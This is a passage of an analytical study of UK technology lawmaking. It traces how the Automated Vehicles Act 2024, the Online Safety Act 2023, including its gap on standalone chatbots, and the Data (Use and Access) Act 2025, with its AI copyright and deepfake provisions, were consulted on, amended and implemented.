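In August 2022 ministers chose the competent and careful driver as the standard for self-driving vehicles and consulted on that choice for eight weeks. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2024) reports 74 responses. Of the 66 that officials could classify, they judged 56% to be in favour, 39% against and 5% neutral. Both supporters and opponents asked what "competent and careful" would mean in practice. Ministers kept the standard and promised to explain it later. In September 2023 the House of Commons Transport Committee called the standard "too weak and too vague". An MP later quoted that verdict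 in the committee debate on the bill, as recorded in Streetguide's *Parliamentary Debate*.

The bill the government introduced in the Lords on 8 November 2023 did not mention the careful and competent driver. Clause 1 referred to "an acceptably safe standard", and Clause 2 required ministers to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making the roads safer than they would otherwise be. At second reading the minister said the government intended to base those principles on the careful and competent driver, according to Parallel Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill*. This was close to the advice of the Commissions, which had wanted the standard in guidance, but it left a later minister free to choose a weaker one.

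Peers tried to close that gap. For the committee stage, the Labour peer Lord Liddle tabled an amendment to replace "acceptably safe standard" with the level of safety of a careful and competent human driver (House of Lords, *Automated Vehicles Bill* amendment list). His colleague Lord Tunnicliffe proposed a similar change to clause 2. Lord Hampton went further and asked for road safety to become "significantly better for all road users". At report stage the minister, Lord Davies of Gower, tabled the government's own version as Amendment 3, which requires ministers to write principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In the debate of 6 February 2024, the opposition welcomed this as "a very sound definition" of safe enough (Parallel Parliament, *Automated Vehicles Bill Debate*, 2024).

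In Russell and colleagues' terms, this is a government amendment that began with pressure from Parliament. But the standard was already government policy, and the options behind it came from the Law Commissions. Parliament added a legal minimum that ministers can't abandon without another Act.

It is harder to say how much else Parliament changed, because there seems to be no count that separates the bill's substantive amendments from its technical ones. Amendment 3 is clearly substantive. The government also tabled an amendment specifying which kinds of organisation ministers must consult about the safety principles, including businesses that make the vehicles. Other proposals at report stage concerned the powers of the rail and road regulator, information sharing with the devolved governments, and accessibility. According to UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill to undergo further scrutiny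 in the Lords*, peers voted only once at that stage, on whether to make ministers set up an advisory council. This suggests little conflict, although ministers can avoid votes by making concessions, as they did on the safety standard.

### Where the Act stands in late 2026

The bill became law on 20 May 2024, 194 days after its introduction and two days before the prime minister called a general election. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission recommendations* (2025) records that the Arbitration Bill, which was also based on Law Commission work and introduced in the same month as the Automated Vehicles Bill, fell because of the election. A new government had to reintroduce it, and it became law in February 2025. The Automated Vehicles Bill could also have fallen if debate had lasted a few more weeks.

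Most of the Act still depends on rules that ministers have not made. They held a call for evidence on the safety principles in the summer of 2025 and published a draft for consultation on 17 June 2026. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. In the draft, the Department for Transport sets the safety standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest level the Act allows. It argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that setting one would delay the vehicles and go beyond a planned international regulation. The draft lists ten principles, such as obeying traffic laws, responding to hazards early and interacting safely with vulnerable road users.

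The draft contains no numerical target, although the Commissions recommended a measurable standard. The department has a reasonable argument for leaving one out. Britain has too few self-driving vehicles to produce reliable crash statistics, and a regulator has to decide on a new model before the model has a crash record. The Commissions had accepted that measurement would mostly come later, once vehicles were in use. But a number would be most useful at that stage, and the department is still working out how to monitor vehicles in use.

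By 2026 the government was seeking views on the safety standard for the third time since the Commissions' last paper. Respondents still had no agreed definition of a careful and competent driver. In workshops commissioned by the department, members of the public often found the phrase ambiguous, but liked it better once they understood that it meant safer than average.

Other parts of the system are further behind. A call for evidence on approval, authorisation, data, cybersecurity, enforcement and investigations closed on 5 March 2026, and Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* later noted that the government had yet to respond. The minister told MPs in June that the full framework should be ready by late 2027, according to a summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026). A 2018 Act already lets ministers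 list vehicles as automated, but the lawyers Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) found in June that ministers had never listed any.

One part of the Act already in operation is a permit scheme for driverless passenger services, which opened in May 2026 so that companies could run pilots before the full system is ready. London's first robotaxi service, run by Uber with cars that use software from the British company Wayve, did not use the scheme. *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London* (Ingham, 2026) reported in August that Transport for London had licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, for trips with a human supervisor. That kind of licence legally requires a person on board. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reported that the permit scheme was still unused in early September.

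The Commissions had recommended that a minister should need the local licensing authority's consent before granting a permit for a driverless service that resembles a taxi. In London, this has raised the question of what the authority should ask for in return for its consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee considers possible criteria in *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), including road danger, congestion, accessibility and passenger safety.

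The Act has gone two and a half years without repeal, but that is weak evidence of durability because so little of it is in use. Its record on timeliness is poor. If ministers keep to their timetable, nine years will have passed between the first consultation paper and a complete system. But the slow pace has not made the main provisions obsolete. The Act assigns responsibility without specifying how the software must work, so Parliament did not have to predict which technology would succeed.

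### How much credit belongs to consulting first

The best evidence for the Commissions' approach is the scheme of legal roles, which respondents helped to simplify before the bill was drafted. The Act's smooth passage through Parliament is weaker evidence, because the subject was unusually easy to agree on. The Act covers one kind of machine in one setting, and manufacturers wanted a law because they could not sell self-driving vehicles without one. An MP in the Commons committee debate spoke of "broad, cross-party support for the concept". Ministers also chose which subject to send to the Commissions, so the selection problem applies here too.

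The same method has produced different results on other subjects. In April 2014 the Law Commissions published a report on regulating health professionals, with a draft bill. Eleven years later the Ministry of Justice still listed its recommendations as in the process of implementation. A report on electronic trade documents, also with a draft bill, came out in March 2022, and the bill was law by July 2023. The same kind of body prepared all three projects carefully, so the differences must come largely from the subject, the politics or the time available in Parliament.

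The automated vehicles report had no draft bill attached, and the government did not publish one for a committee to examine. The Transport Committee could therefore examine only the policy, and its report came out less than eight weeks before the bill. A committee with a draft could have noticed that the government's chosen safety standard was missing from the text. Peers had to raise the omission after the bill was introduced.

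The bill may also have passed easily because it postponed some of the hardest decisions. The Law Commissions left regulators more discretion than they would have in a mature industry, because they expected the technology to develop in ways they could not foresee. That was sensible, but it let MPs and peers agree on the standard of a careful and competent driver without agreeing on how many crashes such a driver would have.

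## The Online Safety Act 2023: a scrutinised draft that was still heavily amended

Unlike the Automated Vehicles Bill, the Online Safety Act 2023 went through a joint committee of both Houses in draft, which makes it the main British test of what publishing a draft does for a technology law. The Act, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces, requires social media companies, search engines and some other online services to protect their users from illegal content, and to protect children from some legal content as well. Ministers accepted dozens of the committee's recommendations, yet Parliament still made several hundred amendments after the bill was introduced.

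| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| White paper on online harms | April 2019 |
| Draft bill | 12 May 2021 |
| Joint committee's report | 14 December 2021 |
| Introduction in the Commons | 17 March 2022 |
| Return to a Commons committee | December 2022 |
| Introduction in the Lords | 18 January 2023 |
| Royal Assent | 26 October 2023 |

Publishing a draft first did not lead to a quick passage. The bill took 588 days from introduction to Royal Assent, about three times as long as the Automated Vehicles Bill.

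### What the joint committee heard and won

According to the minutes of the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill, the two Houses appointed its members only in July 2021, two months after ministers had presented the draft, and told them to report by 10 December. They reported four days late, 216 days after the draft came out. Sargeant and Pannell found an average of 133 days, but a good part of the 216 was waiting time and the summer recess. Walsh (2021), in *Carnegie UK responds to the report of the Joint Committee*, put the inquiry itself at little more than three months.

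In that time the committee held 11 evidence sessions and four roundtables, visited Brussels, and received more than 230 written submissions. Wired-Gov's *Government responds to Joint Committee’s recommended improvements to Online Safety Bill* (2022) lists some of the witnesses: the footballer Rio Ferdinand, the whistle-blowers Frances Haugen and Sophie Zhang, the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, and Ian Russell, the father of Molly Russell. The members heard over 50 hours of testimony and wrote a report of more than 190 pages. The report recommended "major changes", according to SCL's *Joint Committee makes recommendations on Online Safety Bill* (2021).

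Ministers replied to the committee on the day they introduced the bill. In the UK government's *Government response to the Joint Committee report* (2022), they said they had incorporated 66 of its recommendations. This is far more than the average of about 16 per draft bill that ministers fully or partly accepted in the eight cases *Building Legislative Capacity* covers. But ministers announced the figure without giving the total number of recommendations, so we cannot calculate an acceptance rate to compare with the 44% for those eight bills. The 66 is also the government's own count. On several points ministers replied that the bill already did what the committee wanted, which an independent researcher might not count as acceptance.

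The content of the amendments is better evidence than their number, and some of the changes were large. The draft did not cover pornography sites that published their own videos instead of letting users post them. The committee objected, and ministers required every service that publishes or displays pornography to keep children away from it. They also required the largest and riskiest services to act against fraudulent advertisements. The committee wanted Parliament to list priority offences, the crimes that companies must look out for without waiting for a complaint, in the bill itself. Ministers agreed, partly because the duties could then take effect sooner.

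Ministers turned down the committee's more ambitious ideas. The committee had asked them to restructure the bill so that it opened with a short list of objectives, which would bind Ofcom and form the basis for everything else in the bill. One objective was that companies should reduce foreseeable harm from the "operation and design" of their platforms. Ministers said they agreed with all the objectives but that the proposed structure would give a regulator unprecedented power and leave companies unsure of their obligations. They also refused to make Ofcom's codes of practice binding, because companies might find other, equally effective ways to protect users.

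At least part of the first idea seems to have been adopted later. In evidence published in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), Andrew Breeze, a director at Ofcom, pointed to the objectives on the first page of the Act.

### How many amendments, and of what kind

The bill changed little at its first committee stage in the Commons. According to *What's next?* by Woods, Perrin and colleagues (2022), 17 MPs went through 194 clauses and 14 schedules in about 26 hours of debate, half the time the joint committee had spent listening to witnesses. The MPs considered over 150 amendments, but the minister, Chris Philp, accepted none from the opposition and kept the government's own to a handful. Ministers have political reasons to resist amendments whatever the quality of a bill, so the small number of changes that summer is weak evidence of whether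 the text was sound. A Commons select committee reported at about the same time that several urgent problems remained, according to SCL's *DCMS Select Committee issues report on Online Safety Bill* (2022).

Most of the amendments came in the Lords. The House of Lords' *Motions to be moved on consideration of Commons amendments and reasons* (2023) refers to a Lords amendment numbered 391, so the Lords made at least 391. Nobody seems to have published a count that separates technical amendments from substantive ones.

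Many of the amendments were plainly technical. One, in UK Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* amendment list, replaced the words "subsection (2)(a)" with "this section". Another, in Parallel Parliament's *Report (3rd Day)* (2023), inserted two cross-references in clause 38 because the minister was changing clause 39. The minister was changing one policy, on how Ofcom, ministers and Parliament share control over the codes of practice, but each clause that mentioned the old arrangement needed its own numbered amendment.

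If around 75% of the 391 amendments were non-substantive, as Russell and Cowley found for government bills in general, about 100 would be substantive. The true number could easily be quite different, because this bill was unusually long and contentious.

The total of 391 also leaves out everything the Commons did before January 2023, including the removal of a central part of the bill, and it doesn't measure how much new law was added. Tech Policy Press's *UK Online Safety Bill Enters Final Stages* reported that the bill had more than doubled in length over the years, to around 300 pages, as successive ministers added requirements and offences.

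### The large late changes

#### Legal but harmful content

Some lawful material can still do serious damage, such as racist or misogynistic abuse that falls short of a crime. The bill ministers introduced required the largest companies to state in their terms and conditions how they would treat such material when adults might see it, and to follow those terms. A company could choose to ban the material, limit it or even promote it, but opponents feared that companies would remove lawful speech as a precaution.

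Ministers announced on 28 November 2022 that, to protect freedom of expression, they would drop these duties. The Commons had already finished committee stage, so the bill had to go back to a public bill committee, according to *House of Commons*, Today's Family Lawyer's overview of the bill's passage. Ministers replaced the duties with tools for adults to control what they see, and a rule that the largest companies could remove legal content only where their own terms provided for it.

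Early scrutiny had identified the problem. The Commons select committee examined the draft alongside the joint committee and, according to SCL, pointed to tensions in its treatment of legal but harmful content. On the day of the joint committee's report, the fact-checking charity Full Fact (2021) warned that "real questions remain" about freedom of expression. Ministers simplified the duties but kept them, then removed them eight months after introduction. The most obvious change by then was in the government, as the Conservative Party had replaced its leader twice between July and October.

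Publishing a draft guarantees scrutiny only of the policy it contains, and the new provisions got much less attention in the Commons than the old ones had. The adult duties had been through a published draft, two committee inquiries and a full committee stage. MPs examined their replacement in three sittings, two on 13 December and one on 15 December.

#### Senior managers

Criminal liability for managers grew in steps. The draft bill included a power to prosecute senior managers whose companies failed to give Ofcom information it had demanded, but delayed its use. The joint committee wanted executives to answer for their companies' conduct, and ministers introduced a bill that brought the power forward to about two months after Royal Assent.

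Conservative backbenchers Bill Cash and Miriam Cates wanted the bill to go further. They tabled an amendment for the January 2023 report stage, and enough of their colleagues supported it to threaten a rebellion. According to Carnegie UK, a charitable foundation that followed the bill closely, they won a promise that ministers would amend the bill in the Lords to make senior managers criminally liable for failures to comply with the regime, on the model of an Irish Act of 2022. The joint committee had argued for the same principle with evidence a year earlier and got part of it, and the backbenchers got the rest because they could threaten to defeat the government.

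#### Harm by design

Peers did defeat the government on a related point, voting to widen the Act's idea of harm to include the effects of algorithms and other features of a platform's design as well as content. Mishcon de Reya's *The Online Safety Bill key amendments in the Lords* reports that Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who had sat on the joint committee, gave the example of platforms pushing videos of the influencer Andrew Tate to hundreds of thousands of children, simply by recommending to boys what other boys were watching.

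According to Wiggin's *UK House of Commons responds to House of Lords amendments*, the Commons offered compromise amendments rather than accept the peers' wording as it stood. In the debate of 12 September 2023, recorded by Streetguide, the minister told MPs that the government had now dealt with concerns about design. He also thanked Ian Russell and other bereaved parents for championing one of the bill's provisions. Russell had given evidence to the joint committee two years earlier, and Kidron had been one of its members. The committee had included design among its objectives, and ministers had replied that the bill already covered it. The committee's work seems to have mattered here mainly by preparing people who could press the point again when they had votes.

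### The chatbot gap

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two days after ministers announced that they were dropping the adult duties. Parliament spent almost eleven more months on the bill, including its whole passage through the Lords, but the final Act did not clearly cover ChatGPT.

The difficulty lies in how the Act defines the services it covers. Woodhouse's *The Online Safety Act* (2026) describes two main kinds. A *user-to-user service* lets people post content that other users can see, as on a social network or a forum. A *search service* is one like Google or Bing. A chatbot falls under the Act's main duties if it happens to fit one of these definitions. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) explains that some chatbots count as search services because they search the live internet, and others as user-to-user services because people can share content on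 them.

Suppose three companies sell chatbots built on the same model, and all three chatbots will write terrorist propaganda on request. The first chatbot also searches the web, so it is a search service. The second lets users share their conversations with each other, so it is a user-to-user service. The third answers only from what its model has learned and has no sharing feature. Ofcom can act against the first two companies for failing to deal with the risk, but not against the third.

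The pornography duty that ministers added in 2022 applies to services that publish or display pornographic content, whether or not users supplied it. A company whose chatbot produces pornography may therefore have to keep children out even if it offers neither search nor sharing. The joint committee had noticed that a pornography site could avoid the rules because of where its videos came from. The same weakness remained in the rest of the bill and later became apparent with chatbots.

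Sir Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible when the white paper came out, explained why the Act relies on a general duty of care in the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), a transcript of evidence to the Lords. He argued that a list of dos and don'ts for online platforms goes out of date almost as soon as it is written. That is a good argument about harms, but the Act has fixed definitions of who owes the duty, so its flexibility doesn't help with a service outside those definitions.

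#### What Ofcom could and could not do

Ofcom acknowledged the problem in February 2026, when Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AI chatbots and image generators included activities that "do not fall squarely" within its online safety remit. He called the pace of change Ofcom's biggest challenge, even though it employs around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning.

Ofcom's investigation of the social network X had just shown the gap. It concerned sexualised images that users had made with Grok, X's chatbot. The Act applied because X is a user-to-user service. But Grok is also available on its own, and Ofcom could not investigate the standalone version in the same way, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). Chatbots were also widely used by then. Ofcom's *Eight in 10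 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that two thirds of adults use them too, and that both children and adults were turning to them for companionship.

#### The repair, through two other bills

Ministers used the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already in the Lords and dealt with subjects such as knife crime and antisocial behaviour, instead of introducing a new online safety bill. On 2 March 2026, Hanson and Levitt told peers in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) that work with Ofcom had found the Act's application to generative AI "uneven", and described a new clause to address this. The bill became law eight weeks later, on 29 April.

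Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* inserts section 216A into the Online Safety Act. The new section lets ministers amend almost any part of the Online Safety Act by regulations, in order to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit priority offences. An AI service is any internet service that can generate content with AI, however small a part of the service that is. Ministers can give providers of these services the same duties on illegal content that social networks have, let Ofcom fine them, exempt some kinds of service, and change any of the Act's definitions except that of harm.

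Lawyers call this a Henry VIII power, because it lets ministers change an Act of Parliament without a new Act. Both Houses must approve the regulations but cannot amend them. Ministers argued in the memorandum that they did not yet have the evidence to decide which duties would work for chatbots, and that once they had it they did not want to wait for another suitable bill.

Many peers wanted something more direct, and on 18 March they voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain kinds of content. In *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, RPC expected the government to resist this in the Commons because ministers preferred to extend regulation. Their December announcement about closing the gap mentions only the regulations.

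Section 216A concerns only illegal content, whereas the Online Safety Act also makes the services it covers protect children from some legal material, such as content that encourages eating disorders. If a standalone chatbot coaches a 14-year-old to starve herself without breaking the criminal law, regulations under section 216A would not obviously cover it. Ministers may be able to use the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 instead, which also received Royal Assent on 29 April. It began in 2024 as an education bill. Peers tried to add age limits for social media, but the government replaced their proposals with a broad delegated power (DLA Piper, 2026). Ministers have 12 months from publishing a progress statement to produce the first regulations, and a further six if they explain the delay (Mondaq, *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*).

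As of December 2026, the power in section 216A is law, but no duties have yet been made under it. Ministers opened a seven-week consultation on 8 December, closing on 26 January 2027, and plan to lay regulations before Parliament later that year. The consultation covers chatbots, image, video and audio generators, and AI tools that act on a user's behalf. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reported that the proposals include a new category of AI service, and that ministers want views on how to close the gap rather than whether to. Until regulations take effect, a chatbot that neither searches the web nor lets users share content remains outside the Act's main duties. Even then, the law will apply to services and the illegal content they produce, and it contains no rules for frontier models themselves, such as requirements to test them before release.

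For chatbots, the government reversed the order it had followed for the original Act, amending first and consulting afterwards. This gave ministers the power quickly, but the consultation comes more than four years after ChatGPT's release, and Parliament voted on the power without seeing any of the duties ministers would impose under it.

### Did scrutiny of the draft fail?

A critic of draft bills could argue that the joint committee achieved little, since the bill doubled in length, took 391 Lords amendments, lost some of its duties and omitted chatbots. The committee's defenders could reply that it got dozens of improvements into the text, and that the later changes came from new prime ministers, rebellious backbenchers and a technology that arrived after it had reported.

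The large changes mostly support the case for scrutinising bills in draft. Scrutiny had already found weaknesses in how the draft dealt with legal but harmful content, senior managers and platform design, but ministers rejected the advice or took only part of it. They conceded after introduction, when resisting had become harder. The politics had changed by then, but in favour of arguments ministers had already heard. If ministers had taken more of the advice in 2021, Parliament would probably have had less to amend.

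The gap on chatbots is harder to blame on one stage. The joint committee reported almost a year before ChatGPT came out. Chatbots existed in 2021, so a member could have asked what would happen to a service that produced its own content, but treating this as urgent would have taken unusual foresight. Peers had less excuse, because they had the bill from January to September 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous, and could have changed the definitions. Amendment after introduction is supposed to let Parliament respond to events, but here Parliament did not respond in time.

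The amendments also don't show whether the finished Act is clear. Damian Collins, who chaired the joint committee and was later briefly the minister for the bill, told the Communications and Digital Committee in November 2026 that Ofcom was misreading it. He said that the Act requires companies to look for illegal content and prevent users from coming across it, but that Ofcom believes they have no duty to search proactively. Lorna Woods, a law professor whose work helped to shape the Act, told the same hearing that Ofcom had concentrated on measures the Act specifically mentions, such as age checks and systems for taking content down. Both have a stake in the Act's reputation and may find it easier to blame the regulator than the text. But if the people who designed a law disagree with its regulator about its main duty, the drafting is at least partly at fault, and the joint committee's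 scrutiny and two years of amendments did not fix it.

It is also early to judge the Act's results. The duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025, and Woodhouse reports that the government expects full implementation by mid-2027, eight years after the white paper. The chair of the Lords committee cited an Ofcom finding that children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly nine months after the child safety duties began. Woods replied that enforcement had barely started, and Wright said that new harms might be appearing as fast as companies dealt with old ones.

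To decide between the critic and the defender, someone would have to trace each substantive amendment to its origin, as Russell and colleagues did for 12 other bills. The critic is right if many of the amendments corrected wording in the May 2021 draft that the joint committee had let pass, and the defender is right if most of them responded to later events or dealt with points on which ministers had refused the committee's advice.

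A researcher should count separately the amendments to clauses that ministers wrote after the committee reported, such as those on fraudulent advertising and pornography sites. The committee had asked for these clauses but never saw them in draft. If they needed a lot of correction, part of the high total would result from ministers accepting the committee's advice, and a second, shorter review of the revised text might have prevented those amendments.

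The courts may provide another kind of evidence. If a company challenges Ofcom over how far companies must search for illegal content, judges will have to decide what the duty means. If they rule that companies need not search, that would show that the Act's text failed to express what Collins says Parliament intended, despite scrutiny before and after the bill was introduced.

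## The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025: AI and copyright fought out by amendment

Most of the large changes to the Online Safety Bill dealt with questions its joint committee had already raised. With the Data (Use and Access) Bill, peers tried to add a subject that ministers had never meant to include. The bill covered digital identity checks, schemes such as open banking that let customers share their data between businesses, and a register of underground pipes and cables. The Conservatives had proposed these measures when in government, and their spokesman Viscount Camrose said in debate that the bill's original conception "did not even address AI and copyright" (Parallel Parliament, *Commons Reason*, 2025).

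The government introduced the bill in the Lords on 23 October 2024, and it became law on 19 June 2025, according to *Data (Use and Access) Act*, a page of documents from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In the last weeks before it became law, the two Houses disagreed only about whether AI developers should have to reveal which copyrighted works they had used to train their models.

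### A bill and a consultation on the same question

Companies train the most capable AI models on billions of texts, images and recordings, many of them under copyright. Baroness Jones, the minister in charge of the bill in the Lords, told peers that a company copying works in the UK for this purpose needs a licence unless an exception applies. If the company copies them in another country, that country's law applies. But authors and musicians often cannot find out whether a company has used their work. Baroness Kidron, the former film director who had pressed ministers on platform design in the Online Safety Bill, said that "what you cannot see you cannot enforce", in a debate on 12 May 2025 transcribed by Westminster Brief.

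On 17 December 2024, eight weeks after introducing the bill, the government opened a consultation on copyright and AI. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the four options it offered:

- leave the law as it is
- strengthen copyright, so that developers need a licence in all cases
- create a broad exception that lets developers copy works for training
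- create an exception from which copyright owners can opt out, with measures to make developers more open about what they use

Ministers preferred the opt-out. Many people in the creative industries thought it would be impractical and would reduce the value of their work, and the data bill gave their allies in the Lords a chance to act before ministers made a final decision. The bill also already created powers over companies' "business data". One of Kidron's amendments treated information about training data as business data, so that ministers could use those powers to enforce the new duty.

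Peers first voted on the issue four weeks before the consultation closed on 25 February 2025. Lord Baker, a former Conservative cabinet minister, complained that consultation normally comes before report stage. Ministers could have avoided the clash by consulting earlier, though they had not expected to need an answer for this bill.

### What Kidron's amendments would have required

Kidron's first package would have applied UK copyright law explicitly to AI companies wherever they were based, according to Alliance News' *UK government defeat in Lords over protecting copyright from AI* (2025). After MPs removed it, Kidron proposed a slimmer version, amendment 49B, which is set out in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* list of motions. It would have obliged ministers to lay regulations before Parliament within 12 months, covering any business that offered an AI model to a significant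 number of people in the UK. The business would have had to do three things:

- publish information about the text and data used at every stage of training, and about material the model looks up when it answers
- give copyright owners an effective way to identify every individual work of theirs that it had used
- name its web crawlers, the programs that collect data from websites, and state who was responsible for each and what it was for

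Ministers could have set lighter rules for small companies. The duty would have covered frontier models as well as other models, but only for copyright purposes, so it would not have required developers to test a model or report on its dangers.

Baroness Jones objected that much of the material on the internet carries no clear label showing who owns it, so companies might be unable to list individual works. She also said that nobody had assessed what the duty would cost businesses, that some might decide not to offer their services in Britain, and that no existing regulator had the skills or money to enforce it. Her main objection was that ministers could not prejudge the 11,500 responses to the consultation. One peer answered the first objection by citing LAION, a dataset that documents more than five billion images and that companies already search on behalf of copyright owners. LAION shows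 that developers can keep detailed records of some material, but not that they could identify the owner of every text they have collected.

Peers also denied that a transparency duty would prejudge anything. Suppose a novelist suspects that a company trained its chatbot on her books. If the company needed a licence, she has to know what it used before she can sue or ask for a fee. If the law lets companies use any book whose author has not opted out, she needs the same information to check that they respected her choice. The information would be of little use to her only under a broad exception, which would leave her without a claim. Peers therefore had a good case that some duty of disclosure would fit most of the options open to ministers. The government had a better case on the details, because identifying every work is a much heavier duty than describing the main sources, and ministers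 had not yet worked out which would be enough.

### Five defeats in the Lords

Peers defeated the government on copyright five times in 2025.

| Date | House | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Lords | Added Kidron's first package, 145–126 |
| March | Commons | Removed it in committee |
| 12 May | Lords | Voted for regulations within 12 months, 272–125 |
| 14 May | Commons | Rejected them |
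| 19 May | Lords | Voted for regulations within six months of a government report |
| 22 May | Commons | Rejected them, 195–124 |
| 2 June | Lords | Voted for a draft bill within three months of that report |
| 3 June | Commons | Rejected it |
| 4 June | Lords | Insisted on the draft bill, 221–116 |
| 10 June | Commons | Rejected it again and offered concessions |
| 11 June | Lords | Accepted the concessions without a vote |

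Ministers made their first concession in the Commons on 7 May, adding duties to report on copyright and AI and to assess the economic impact of the options. TheyWorkForYou's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025) shows that MPs also changed the long title that day to mention copyright works and AI. Peers thought the reports were too weak. After more than 400 artists and creative leaders wrote to the prime minister, Kidron's side won by 147 votes on 12 May, up from 19 in January. Complete Music Update's *Government should have “leapt at opportunity” to save creative industries says Kidron* (2025) reported that support grew slightly again in the 19 May vote.

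The Commons rejected both versions of the regulations by claiming financial privilege. MPs control public spending, so they can refuse a Lords amendment that would cost public money without giving any other reason. Kidron's next version, amendment 49F, avoided this problem by placing duties only on ministers. Peers had failed to write the rule themselves, so the amendment asked for a slower route, in which ministers would have had to publish a draft bill on transparency and send it to a committee for pre-legislative scrutiny.

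MPs now had to give a reason, and they said it was inappropriate to require draft legislation within three months of the report. Baroness Jones told peers that a draft bill was "not a plan to solve the problem" and could delay the reforms they wanted. Kidron admitted on 4 June that there were better amendments than this one, and urged ministers to propose something closer to the one peers had passed a few weeks before. By then the rules of ping-pong had led peers to replace a duty on AI companies with a duty on ministers to draft such a duty.

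Peers insisted on the draft bill that day, risking a deadlock that would have killed the whole data bill. Kidron promised to accept whatever MPs decided, and on 10 June MPs offered alternatives.

At the final debate on 11 June, reported in Parallel Parliament's *Commons Amendments* (2025), the composer Lord Berkeley proposed one more amendment, which would have made developers publish a statement of the copyright works they had used without a licence and left the owners to sue. He withdrew it, saying that "enough probably is enough". The government's chief whip complained that peers had spent nearly 44 hours on the bill, including nine and a half on the last four rounds of ping-pong.

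### What the Act requires on copyright

The final text puts three duties on the secretary of state and none on developers. Section 135 requires an assessment of the economic impact of the four options in the consultation. Section 136 requires a report, with proposals, within nine months of Royal Assent. Section 137 requires a progress statement within six months if the assessment and report have not appeared by then.

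Section 136, in Part 7 of the Act (*Other provision about use of, or access to, data*), requires the report to cover technical standards for controlling the use of works, the effect of copyright on developers' access to data, disclosure by developers, licensing, and enforcement. For each of these, ministers must also consider AI systems developed outside the UK.

After the version of 7 May, the last rounds of ping-pong shortened the deadline from 12 months to nine. They also required ministers to cover enforcement and overseas systems, and to report on their progress. Ministers set up working groups with parliamentarians and technical experts as well. The Act did not require developers to disclose anything about their training data.

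### A narrower amendment that succeeded

Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer, used the same bill to make it a crime to create a fake intimate image of someone without consent. She had first proposed the offence in a private member's bill. A new version in the UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* amendment list for the Lords committee stage covered anyone who created or solicited a "digitally produced sexually explicit photograph or film" of another person. Kidron was one of its supporters.

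Ministers had promised in their election manifesto to ban sexually explicit deepfakes, and they drafted their own clause. At report stage on 28 January, the justice minister Lord Ponsonby thanked Owen for "tireless campaigning", according to Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day) (Continued)* (2025). The government added its offence at third reading on 5 February, but peers thought the clause too weak and defeated ministers twice. Church in Parliament's *Votes* (2025) records that peers voted by 318 to 130 to remove a defence of "reasonable excuse". Northern Times' *Lords inflict two defeats on Government over new deepfake porn offence* reports a majority of 170 in another vote to strengthen the offence.

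In the Commons, ministers replaced Owen's wording on soliciting with a comprehensive offence of requesting an image and gave prosecutors more time to bring a case. They also restored the defence, arguing that without it a court might find that the offence breached the right to free expression, for example in a case over a satirical picture that was not sexually explicit. Owen wanted narrower defences for political satire and for testing AI models, and doubted that human rights law required anything broader. The two sides settled on a review.

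The offences are in section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which adds them to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. A person commits the first by intentionally creating a "purported intimate image" of someone who does not consent, without reasonably believing that the person consents. A purported intimate image looks like a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state but is not real, or is only partly real. The second offence is requesting such an image. If a man puts a colleague's holiday photograph into an AI tool and produces a realistic nude, he commits the first offence. If he asks a stranger abroad to do it for him, he commits the second, even if the stranger refuses.

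The definition does not mention AI, so it also covers fakes made by hand with editing software and will not go out of date when the tools change. Magistrates can impose a fine, a prison sentence of up to six months, or both. A defendant who claims a reasonable excuse has to prove it. Ministers must publish a review of that defence by February 2028, within two years of the offences taking effect.

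The offences took effect nearly eight months after Royal Assent. In November 2025 a minister promised only to bring them into force "as soon as practicable", according to Parallel Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2025). X's chatbot Grok then produced the sexualised images that Ofcom went on to investigate. According to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images*, that controversy prompted the government to act. A minister signed *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) on 15 January, and the offences came into force on 6 February 2026.

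### The reports of March 2026

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee published a report on AI and copyright in March 2026, shortly before the government's own was due. According to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026), the committee thought copyright law itself was sound and the problems came from widespread unlicensed use and from developers who would not reveal how they trained their models. It asked ministers to rule out the opt-out exception, make transparency about training data a legal obligation, and publish a final decision within a year.

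The government published its report on 18 March, at the end of the nine months. By then officials had read all 11,520 consultation responses. Many repeated template letters, so the total reflects how well the creative industries had organised as well as how many people held a view. Most respondents had rejected the opt-out, and ministers announced that it was no longer their preferred option.

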